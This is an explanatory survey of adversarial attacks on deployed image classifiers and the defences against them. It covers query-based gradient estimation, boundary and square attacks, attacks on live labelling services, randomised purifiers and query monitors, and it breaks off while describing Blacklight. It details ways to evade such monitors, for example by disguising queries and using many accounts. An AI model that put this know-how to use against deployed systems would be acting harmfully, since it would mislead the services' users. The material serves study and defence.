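# Adversarial attacks on deployed image and image-text models, frozen and continuously learning

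## Classifiers, scores and queries: the background

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model uses inputs designed to make the model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker has chosen. Researchers have studied these attacks most in image models. An attacker changes a photograph slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and a model that labelled it "cat" now labels it something else. A small change computed to alter a model's output in this way is called an adversarial perturbation. Many image models now run as web services, where anyone can submit a picture and read the result, and that access is enough for an attacker to push the results in a chosen direction. Some deployed models also keep learning from the pictures people submit, so an attacker can change the model itself and therefore the answers other people get.

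### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a size many classifiers accept, is a list of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 50,176 pixels. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter list of scores, one for each class. A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights by running labelled pictures through the network and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

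The scores from the last layer usually go through the softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. People read these numbers as confidences. The label is the class with the highest score, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write as argmax f_k(x), where f_k(x) is the score of image x for class k. Images on which the two leading classes tie form the decision boundary, and changing an image's label means moving the image across that boundary.

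### What comes back through a web interface

A company can put a classifier online without publishing its weights. Customers reach the model through an API, an address where a program sends a picture and gets back a structured reply. One input and its reply make up a query. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, sorts interfaces by how much their replies contain. Some return a confidence for every class, some return confidences for only the top few, and some return only the label, as a face-matching tool does when it answers "match" or "no match".

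Big commercial labelling services tend to return only their highest-scoring labels. Google Cloud returns ten by default, each with a score from 0 to 1. For a sample photograph of a street at night, it returns Street 0.873, Snapshot 0.852, Town 0.848, Night 0.804 and Alley 0.713. These scores add up to far more than one, so each is a separate confidence in its own label. Firebase's *Image Labeling*, the page for Google's app developers, puts the vocabulary at more than 10,000 labels, so a customer sees only a small fraction of them for any image. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, drops every label under 55% confidence by default and never returns more than 1,000.

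Some filters return less information. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that checks a picture for five kinds of content (adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy) and rates each only in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An attacker querying such a filter can see the effect of a small change to the picture only if it alters one of those ratings.

### Levels of access

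Attackers also differ in what they know before they send anything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Outsiders rarely have that knowledge, but researchers study the case because it shows the worst that could happen. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. A black-box attacker has the ordinary interface and little or nothing else. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking an image service knows that the inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

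A score-based attack uses the numerical confidences a model returns. The attacker changes the image slightly, submits it, and checks whether the score of the target class went up. By repeating this enough times, the attacker can estimate the direction in which the score rises fastest, without access to the model's weights.

A label-only attack (NIST's term is "decision-based") uses only the model's final decision. Almost any small change to the image leaves the label the same, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Attackers usually start with a picture that already gets the wanted label and move it towards the original while keeping that label. Neither kind of attack needs a huge number of queries under laboratory conditions. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000, and Suya and colleagues note that when all the scores are available, many attacks that accept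 any wrong label succeed in under 100.

So far, attacks that use more information about a model's output are not always stronger. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for interfaces that return the top few scores, although they think deployed services are most likely to work this way. They adapted a better method to this setting and compared the two attacks, allowing each 100,000 queries and only the top label's confidence. Their attack beat the older one by a wide margin, but an existing attack that uses only the label did better than both. They suspect that techniques for this setting are missing and that methods from well-studied settings will not simply carry over. Hiding scores may therefore protect a service less than its operator hopes.

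A transfer attack can work without queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they hold as a stand-in for the deployed one, and then tries it on the target. This can succeed because models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same altered picture, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The chance of success depends on how similar the two models are. Suya and colleagues cite work in which success fell significantly once the surrogate's training data no longer overlapped heavily with the target's. Many attackers combine the methods, using a surrogate to find a promising starting point and queries to correct it.

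### The perturbation budget

An attack is meaningful only if the change to the image is limited, since anyone can get a cat picture labelled "dog" by replacing it with a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed, usually to each pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. This is a limit on the max norm, or ℓ∞. Some studies instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few pixels to change a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 1 for their pictures of handwritten digits, so their ε of 0.25 equals about 64 out of 255. That is a large budget, though people can still read the digits easily.

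An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular label, which is harder. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the study's definition of success, so two rates are comparable only when the goal, budget and access to the model match.

Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker trying to get a picture past a filter wants the filter to be confidently wrong and will change the picture as much as the situation permits, contrary to the common idea that attackers want the smallest change that works. Small changes are still a good way to measure how sensitive a model is. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. They tested the object-recognition system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, with a defence that rejected suspicious inputs.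 The defence helped at small budgets but stopped helping at larger ones, which a test at one small budget would have missed.

### Why aimed changes beat random noise

Random noise changes an input without being aimed at any output. Under the same perturbation budget, it affects the output far less than an aimed change does, and for a simple classifier this difference follows from a few lines of arithmetic.

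Take a linear score, the kind with a single layer and no bends:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can raise each pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lower each one with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds εm to the score, so changing all n pixel values adds εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues give this result for weights of average size m, and stress that the total grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays just as small.

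If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the contributions are +εm or −εm at random and mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is εm√n, just as the numbers of heads and tails in 100 coin tosses typically differ by about ten. The aimed change is εmn, which is √n times as large, or about 388 times for n = 150,528. With weights of 0.001 and a shift of one step out of 255, the aimed change moves the score by 150.5, while the random one typically moves it by about 0.39.

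Equal weights are the best case for the attacker, but weights that follow a bell curve only lower the ratio to about 310. The number of inputs matters more. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with only 2,500 inputs withstood random noise at least 15 times larger than the aimed change that made it misclassify.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. To test this, they computed the gradient once per picture, which gives for each pixel value how fast the model's error rises as that value rises. They then moved every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. On handwritten digits, with the budget of 64 out of 255, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the changed pictures wrong and a small neural network 89.4%. Retraining the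 network on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving its error rate on aimed changes at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on aimed changes reduced it to 17.9%.

Their explanation has not held up as a literal description. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and the output is exactly a linear function of the input within each one. If the linear explanation were correct, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the path in the attack's direction crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

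The square-root factor still holds, because it requires only that the decision boundary be fairly flat near the picture, not that the whole network be linear. Under that condition, Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest aimed change to change the label, where d is the number of inputs. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they put the factor at about 400.

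Their theorem also covers an attacker who picks m directions at random and finds the shortest successful change that uses only those. That change is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one possible in any direction. With one direction in a hundred, it is only ten times the minimum, which in a large photograph may still be invisible. Measurements on four networks, with 1,000 pictures for each, were on average within 10% of this prediction. Outsiders with a limited number of queries are in roughly this position. They can't test all 150,528 values one by one, but they don't need to, because a small share of the possible directions can be enough.

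### From spam filters to image classifiers

Researchers used the same arithmetic to defeat spam filters long before anyone tried it on photographs. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words, starting with those that carried the largest weights, while keeping the message readable. NIST lists an earlier theoretical paper, by Kearns and Li in 1988. For some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion against one non-linear detector of malicious PDF files worked on just 0.025% of them, but they had designed the attack with linear classifiers in mind. That same year Biggio and co-workers used the gradient to evade non-linear classifiers, and showed that an attack computed on a surrogate model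 often also worked on the target. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label, expecting to see the object or its background visibly altered, but found changes almost nobody could see. Their paper, which Biggio and Roli date to 2014, drew wide attention to attacks on image classifiers.

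### Embeddings: comparing images with text

Some classifiers place images and text in a common space instead of using a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents it, and a second network turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

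The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from 1, for lists of numbers that point the same way, through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposites. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96; for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. To label a photograph, a user writes several candidate sentences ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a bus") and picks the one most similar to the photograph. The sentences' lists of numbers are used in the same way as the last layer's weights in an ordinary classifier.

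In an image-text model, a targeted change can push an image's embedding towards that of any sentence or any other image, and no matching class is needed. Attackers can also alter the text, but this is clumsier because words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixel values can, and the altered sentence must still mean the same to a reader. It remains unclear whether checking an image against a text makes a model harder to fool. NIST cites papers reporting some resilience and others reporting attacks that broke such models by altering image and text together.

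### Shifting one answer, or shifting the model

All of this assumes a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. An attack on such a model makes it answer the attacker's picture wrongly but doesn't change its answers to other people's pictures. This is called evasion. Poisoning is supplying inputs meant to change what a model learns, and its victims may be people who never sent an altered picture. It is nearly as old as evasion in practice. NIST traces the first cases to software that detected computer worms, in 2006, and to spam filters, in 2008.

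NIST's scheme assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the time after deployment. A continuously learning model doesn't fit that division because it trains on the queries it answers. An attacker can therefore poison it through queries, without access to the company's data store. Suya and colleagues exclude such changing models from their survey, and results on frozen models don't automatically apply to them. For example, an attacker who estimates a slope from many queries is measuring something that changes between queries.

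Deployed models learn in several ways, and the effect of an attacker's input lasts for a different time in each. With test-time adaptation, a model updates itself from unlabelled inputs while it answers them. Typically it processes a batch of pictures together and adjusts some internal averages to suit them, which helps when, for example, all of them are foggy. One hostile picture in the batch can shift those averages and so change the answers for the rest. Face-recognition systems may instead update a stored template, the embedding kept for each enrolled person, by blending in new photographs they have accepted as that person. An attacker can steer the template with a series of slightly wrong photographs, each close enough to pass, even if the network itself stays frozen. Other systems keep training on a stream of incoming data, with labels from users or from the model's own guesses, and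 whatever an attacker teaches the model stays until later training overwrites it.

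## Google's image-labelling service, attacked through its own answers

In April 2017 Google had a demonstration page for Cloud Vision, its image-labelling service, where anyone could upload a picture and read the labels. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, used the page to test how much random noise the service could tolerate. They added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255. They raised the share of altered values in each picture from 5% in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels.

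Getting the service to mislabel a photograph took 14.25% noise on average across 100 ImageNet images, and 35% was always enough. With 10% noise it labelled a teapot "Biology", and with 20% it labelled an airplane "Bird". On 40 portraits, it stopped detecting the face at 23.8% noise on average. People could still recognise all of these pictures, though the noise was obvious. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 14.25% noise changes about 21,450 colour values. Since the noise affects red, green and blue separately, about 37% of the pixels have at least one wrong value.

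The researchers then ran the noisy pictures through a standard filter, which rebuilds damaged values from their neighbours, before submitting them. The service had given a photograph of a gazelle eight labels, headed by "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%. With 10% noise it returned "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, it returned all eight original labels, each within one percentage point of its original score. Results for the other pictures were similar, so Google could apparently have fixed the problem without retraining. Two years later *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that the service had become more robust but that rotating a picture could still mislead it. Processing the picture first again restored most of the labels.

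But the 2017 test used undirected noise, which wasn't designed to get through the filter. An attacker who can measure how the service responds is harder to defend against.

### Measuring a slope with pairs of queries

Random noise can spoil a label, but to get a chosen label, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers, an attacker has to know which way to change each pixel value. The obvious way to find out is to raise and then lower each value slightly and compare the scores, which takes two queries per value. Doing this for every value in a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker has to repeat it after every step of the attack.

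Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the values together instead. Their method comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of techniques for climbing a function without knowing its formula. The attacker draws a random pattern, with one number for each pixel value, and makes two copies of the picture, one with a small multiple of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the score rises along that pattern. The attacker multiplies the pattern by this slope, does the same with more patterns, and averages the results:

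gradient ≈ (1/m) × the sum over m patterns of [ (F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)) / 2σ ] × u

Here F is the score of the wanted label, x the picture, u a pattern and σ the small multiple.

Take a picture with only two pixel values, a and b, and a score s = 3a − b, a formula the attacker doesn't know. Both values start at 100, so s is 200. The first pattern is (1, 1). Raising both values by one gives 303 − 101 = 202, and lowering both gives 297 − 99 = 198. The score differs by 4 between two pictures that lie two steps apart, so the slope along this pattern is 2. The second pattern is (1, −1). Raising a and lowering b gives 303 − 99 = 204, and the reverse gives 297 − 101 = 196, so the slope is 4. The average is

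½ × [2 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1)] = ½ × (6, −2) = (3, −1)

which is exactly the true gradient, after four queries.

Nudging a and b separately would also have taken four queries, so the saving comes from stopping early. With the first pattern alone, the estimate is (2, 2), which is right about a and wrong about b. The attack uses only the signs, so the attacker would raise both values and move s from 200 to 202, whereas the full estimate would have moved it to 204. In a two-pixel picture, stopping early gives half the gain for half the queries, which is no advantage. In a large picture it helps a great deal because, by the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the gain shrinks much more slowly than the number of patterns. Random patterns also help because, in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, they are almost always nearly perpendicular, so each new pair of queries measures something the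 earlier ones missed.

After each estimate of the gradient, the attacker moves every pixel value a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats the process. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet classifier that they ran themselves, using 1,000 photographs, a randomly chosen wrong label for each, and a budget of about 13 out of 255. When the attacker could see all the scores, 99.2% of the attacks reached the chosen label, with a median of 11,550 queries. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, so a minority of difficult images probably took a large share of the queries.

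### Working with a few scores, or none

Google's service returns only its top labels and their scores. "Dog" isn't among them for a skiing photograph, so an attacker who starts from that photograph has no "dog" score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of a dog. They moved it towards the skiing photograph in small steps, keeping "dog" among the returned labels, and between steps they used paired queries to raise the "dog" score again. The final picture is very close to the skiing photograph, but the service still labels it "dog".

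If the service returns labels without scores, the attacker has to construct a score. Ilyas and colleagues submitted many copies of the current picture, each with slightly different random noise, and measured how often the service returned the label they wanted. If eight of ten noisy copies are labelled "dog", the score is 0.8. A picture well inside the region labelled "dog" scores higher than one near the edge. The paired-query method can increase this score as it would any other.

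On the same ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of pictures with a median of 49,624 queries when it saw only the top label and its score. When it saw only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times as many, because each estimate of the stand-in score takes dozens of queries. At the time, Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries, after the first 2,500, for its detector of explicit pictures. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the scores, $113 with the top label and its score, and $6,500 with the label alone.

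The live Google service was harder to attack because it had several thousand labels and no published list of them, its scores weren't probabilities, and the number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture. The attack still worked. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Google's top labels for it were "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%. The other seven included "Snow", "Arctic", "Winter" and "Ice", so the service still recognised the scene, but the skiing labels had gone. In the 2017 version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues also disguised a photograph of a rifle by pushing down the highest score among all the gun-like labels. Both attacks needed a budget of about 25 out of 255, twice the one in the laboratory. These were single demonstrations with no success rate, so they show that a targeted attack on the service was possible in 2017 but give little indication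 of how often one would have worked.

### Walking along the boundary

At about the same time, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) found a simpler solution to the label-only case in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack doesn't estimate a score. As label-only attacks usually do, it starts from a picture with the label the attacker wants and moves towards the original, following the decision boundary on the way.

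In each round, the attacker first takes a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same, and checks the label. If the label is unchanged, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again. The attacker undoes any step that changes the label. The attacker also uses the share of sideways steps that keep the label to decide how large to make them. Close up, a boundary is nearly flat, and a random step along a flat boundary lands on the right side about half the time. If far fewer than half of the steps keep the label, they are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them.

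The attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture on an ImageNet classifier when run until it stopped improving. One attack with full access to the weights needed only 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. But the final perturbations were about as small as those from the full-access attacks, and most of the improvement came early. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no visible trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

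Brendel and colleagues then attacked two live Clarifai models, one for more than 500 brands and one for more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but they used only the top label. They could make the service return a different brand or person, or none at all, though it was harder to fool than the laboratory models. For a few pictures, such as one with a Shell logo, the change was as small as on ImageNet. For most, the typical change to a pixel value was 100 to 300 times as large, and some pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

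Later work has mostly tried to use fewer queries per step. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several successors, including HopSkipJumpAttack, which estimates the slope of the boundary from yes-or-no answers for images very close to it, and GeoDA, which treats the boundary near the picture as flat and moves toward its nearest point. *ADBA* (2024) uses a single approximate distance to the boundary to choose the better direction in each pair, and reports beating four earlier attacks on six ImageNet classifiers.

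### Changing squares at random

An attacker who can see scores may not need to estimate a slope either. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which means trying a random change and keeping it if it helps. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full budget. It then picks a random square, sets each colour inside it to the full budget up or down, and sends one query. It keeps the square if the correct label's lead over the next-highest label has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

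Squares work because the first layer of most image networks consists of small filters that each read a square patch, and a change affects a filter most when it fills the whole patch. Suppose a filter reads 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker can change 36 pixels. A 6-by-6 square covers 16 complete patches, a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2-by-18 strip covers none. In a test on one ImageNet classifier, attacks with squares took 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered.

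The attack took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries on three ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of about 13 out of 255 and any wrong label counting as success. It failed on 0.3% of pictures for the first classifier and on none for the other two. Under the same budget, Feng and colleagues measured an average of 1,642 for paired queries on a smaller relative of the second classifier. For the third classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the successful pictures, although they had not been computed for that classifier or those pictures. Random noise is weak on average, as the linear arithmetic shows, but some unaimed patterns are much stronger than others, and networks are commonly vulnerable to fine stripes.

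Random search also gets past a common kind of false security, in which a defence flattens a model's scores around each picture. The gradient is then useless, so attacks that follow it fail and the model looks safe, even though a wrong label may lie close by. One such network, for handwritten digits, kept 36.0% accuracy against a gradient attack with full access to the weights and 100 restarts. The Square Attack, with only the scores and a single run of 10,000 queries, cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

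### Letting surrogate models do most of the work

All of these attacks start with no information about the model. Surrogate models give a much better starting point, but they aren't reliable on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted perturbations computed on surrogates transferred to it.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used queries to improve the guess. They computed one perturbation that fooled a group of surrogates and submitted the perturbed picture. If that failed, they made two new pictures, one with more weight on a single surrogate and one with less, submitted both, and kept whichever worked better. They then did the same for the next surrogate. With 20 surrogates, the search covers 20 numbers, while the paired-query method searches over every pixel value in the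 picture.

On laboratory models this cut targeted attacks to about 3 queries per picture. For one of those models the first guess worked on 54% of pictures, and 50 queries raised this to 96%. The attack needs more computing time instead, about 18 seconds per query on a consumer graphics card. Similarity between models still matters. The researchers prepared a sequence of pictures using one classifier and tried it on six others that returned only labels. It fooled five of them almost every time. It fooled the sixth, a vision transformer whose design differs from that of most of the surrogates, on 63% of pictures.

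Against Google's live service, Cai and colleagues took 100 photographs that it labelled correctly and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 12 out of 255. They changed the top label on 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. An earlier surrogate-guided method had reported 8 queries in a similar test. The 2017 noise test by Hosseini and colleagues also needed about three queries per picture, since it took an average of 14.25% noise, added in steps of 5%. Cai and colleagues used surrogates to make a far less visible change, but their goal was easier. They counted any new top label as a success, even a near relative of the old one, while Hosseini and colleagues wanted completely different labels.

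Feng and colleagues ran a stricter test, with less dramatic results, on the tagging service of Imagga, another image-labelling company. They used 20 photographs and at most 500 queries for each, and counted an attack as successful only if all three of the original top labels disappeared from the list. They tried ten existing methods and their own, which learns from surrogate models what successful perturbations tend to look like and then adjusts part of what it has learned through queries. Results for five of the eleven methods are below, with query counts for successful attacks only.

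| Method | Surrogates? | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired queries (Ilyas and colleagues) | no | 30% | 373 | 361 |
| SignHunter: estimates only the sign of each slope | no | 50% | 128 | 71 |
| SimBA: adds or subtracts one ready-made pattern at a time | no | 70% | 155 | 96 |
| TREMBA: searches among patterns from a generator trained on surrogates | yes | 65% | 87 | 51 |
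| Feng and colleagues | yes | 85% | 76 | 21 |

With 20 photographs, each counts for five percentage points, so the new method's lead over SimBA is three photographs. Surrogates didn't help much in general. The five older methods with them succeeded on 48% of photographs on average, and the five without them on 50%. The attackers didn't know Imagga's training data or labels, and a surrogate trained on different data or labels can misdirect the search. In Cai and colleagues' laboratory tests of targeted attacks, the three competing methods that had some success still needed roughly 70 to 270 queries, so the very low counts seem to depend on a large and varied group of surrogates as well as on an easy goal.

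These results from live services are historical, covering Google, Clarifai and Imagga between 2017 and 2022, and a provider can replace the model behind an interface at any time. The attack methods have stayed relevant longer, and more recent work has examined what stops them from working in practice.

### Compression, detectors and human eyes

An altered picture that fools a model may stop fooling it once someone has uploaded, compressed and shared it. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy*, proposed judging attacks by three criteria together: whether the altered picture still fools the model after JPEG compression, whether software can detect it, and whether people notice it. They tested attacks on a classifier that they ran themselves, not a live service, and tried to get photographs of cats labelled "dog". They compared their new method, ECLIPSE, with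 the Square Attack, SimBA and SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that works on image frequencies. ECLIPSE estimates gradients pixel by pixel, blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together, and uses a surrogate model to decide which parts of the picture to alter.

Compression did the most damage to the attacks. Panebianco and colleagues counted an altered picture as surviving if its confidence fell by less than 0.05. Only 18.67% of ECLIPSE's pictures survived, against 15.33% for the Square Attack and 2% or less for both forms of SimBA. They conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases, but that figure is the share of pictures whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, and its median loss under compression was 0.15, so many pictures in the 89% may no longer have been labelled as dogs.

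Software and people disagreed about which attack was hardest to spot. The researchers trained a detector on the frequency patterns in clean and altered pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 against the Square Attack, 0.73 against SimBA-DCT and 0.50 against ECLIPSE. They also asked 127 people, probably most of them students, to rate how altered each picture looked. People saw little or no alteration in 82% of ratings for SimBA-DCT, 63% for ECLIPSE, 27% for SimBA and 9% for the Square Attack, which needs the fewest queries in the laboratory.

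ECLIPSE has the best balance of the four, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, and a service that records its queries can look for a long run of near-identical pictures. The compression and detector tests allowed changes of about 25 out of 255, while the survey allowed about 13, so the study doesn't show that any one set of pictures does well on all three measures.

### Cleaning each picture at random

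JPEG compression and the noise filter of 2017 both clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, but neither protects against an attacker who sends queries through the cleaning step. The filter and the classifier together form a function that turns pictures into scores, and the attacker can measure its slope with paired queries or random squares. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *PuriDefense* that a fixed cleaning step can even make an attack faster, because it squeezes many different pictures into a smaller space.

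Their own defence randomises the cleaning. They trained a set of small networks, called purifiers, to turn altered pictures back into the originals. The system cuts each picture into patches and sends each patch to a purifier picked at random. Each patch passes through only one purifier, so running a large set takes about as much computation as running a single one. The same picture gets slightly different scores if it is submitted twice.

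In the two-pixel example, the four true answers were 202 and 198 for the first pattern and 204 and 196 for the second. Suppose the random cleaning shifts each answer by up to 5, and the attacker receives 199 and 203 for the first pattern and 199 and 201 for the second. The slopes now look like −2 and −1, and the estimate is (−1.5, −0.5) instead of the true (3, −1). The attacker therefore lowers both values, and the score falls from 200 to 198 instead of rising.

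Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The table gives the percentage that the classifier still labelled correctly after an attack of up to 2,500 queries per photograph.

| Defence | No attack | Paired queries | Square Attack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 60.0 |
| Smoothing filter | 76.4 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
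| One fixed purifier | 86.3 | 34.7 | 2.1 | 66.0 |
| Random noise added to each query | 77.1 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 76.4 |
| Training on altered pictures | 85.5 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 84.2 |
| Random purifiers | 84.1 | 81.8 | 67.8 | 82.9 |
| Random purifiers and training on altered pictures | 84.6 | 81.1 | 78.7 | 84.1 |

The smoothing filter did worse than no defence under every attack in the table, and the fixed purifier gave little protection against the Square Attack. Adding random noise helped considerably, although noise was the original problem in 2017. The random purifiers did about as well as retraining the classifier on altered pictures, without requiring retraining, and combining the two worked best against the Square Attack. Even the undefended classifier kept 60.0% accuracy against the label-only Boundary Attack, so an interface that returns only labels gives some protection if attackers can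 make only a limited number of queries.

Guo and colleagues describe accuracy on ordinary pictures as comparable to that of the undefended classifier, but in their results it falls from 94.8% to 84.1%. The share of wrong labels roughly triples, from about 5% to 16%, for every customer, including the great majority who aren't attacking anything. A commercial labelling service might well refuse that trade. The randomness also only slows an attack, because it doesn't remove the perturbations the attacker is looking for. An attacker can cancel out the random shifts by sending the same picture many times and averaging the answers, though halving the remaining error takes four times as many queries. Guo and colleagues' proof shows that the number of queries needed grows with the variety among the purifiers, but that the attack still converges on a picture that fools them on average. They stopped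 at 2,500 queries per picture and did not try the defence on a live service.

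## Services that keep a record of queries

Attackers must send long runs of nearly identical images to average out a random cleaning step, estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary. Honest customers rarely do this, so a service that records queries can look for an attack in progress, which may be easier than detecting a single altered image. Researchers call such defences stateful because the response to a query depends on the queries before it.

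### Counting close neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, put a monitor in front of a classifier that saved each account's queries for a limited time. The monitor computes the average distance between each new picture and the 50 closest saved ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack, clears the saved queries and closes the account.

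Raw pixel values are a poor basis for measuring these distances, since shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels. Chen and colleagues instead trained a small network to turn each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers. The network learned to place photographs close to their rotated, shifted, cropped or brightened copies and far from different photographs. Embeddings also take up less space than pictures, and the service doesn't have to keep its customers' photographs.

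Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. With more neighbours, the monitor can use a looser threshold without raising more false alarms, but it can't flag anything until it has saved that many queries. Chen and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about 50. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, sent in random order, would raise a false alarm.

They then ran two label-only attacks. Both succeeded every time, because this defence only increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries per picture and set off 288 detections. The label-only version of the attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a monitor that needs 50 saved queries and starts afresh after each detection.

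Chen and colleagues also tried disguising the queries. With their most effective disguise, the attack succeeded on 76% of pictures but set off an average of 97 detections per success. The same attack set off only 12 when the detector measured distances between raw pixel values. An attacker with a single account would have to wait for old queries to expire after each detection. If the service saved queries for 100 hours, 97 waits would take more than a year.

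The monitor can't detect attacks that need no queries. It also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier mislabelled 8% of ordinary pictures, so such an attacker would find an error after trying about 13 at random, on average.

### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Closing accounts deters attackers only if new accounts are hard to get. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers have many accounts and carry their progress from one to the next. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the monitor of Chen and colleagues flagged at most 1.8% of an attack's queries, because it clears its record after each alarm. Attackers who kept querying succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases.

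Blacklight compares a fingerprint of each query with those of queries from every account. To make the fingerprint, it rounds the pixel values to coarse steps of 50, which removes most small changes. It then lays the values out in one row and slides a window along it one value at a time. For small pictures the window is 20 values wide, so a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, has 3,053 windows. Blacklight turns each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window. The calculation includes a secret value, so outsiders can't work out the hashes. The first 50 hashes in numerical order become the picture's fingerprint.

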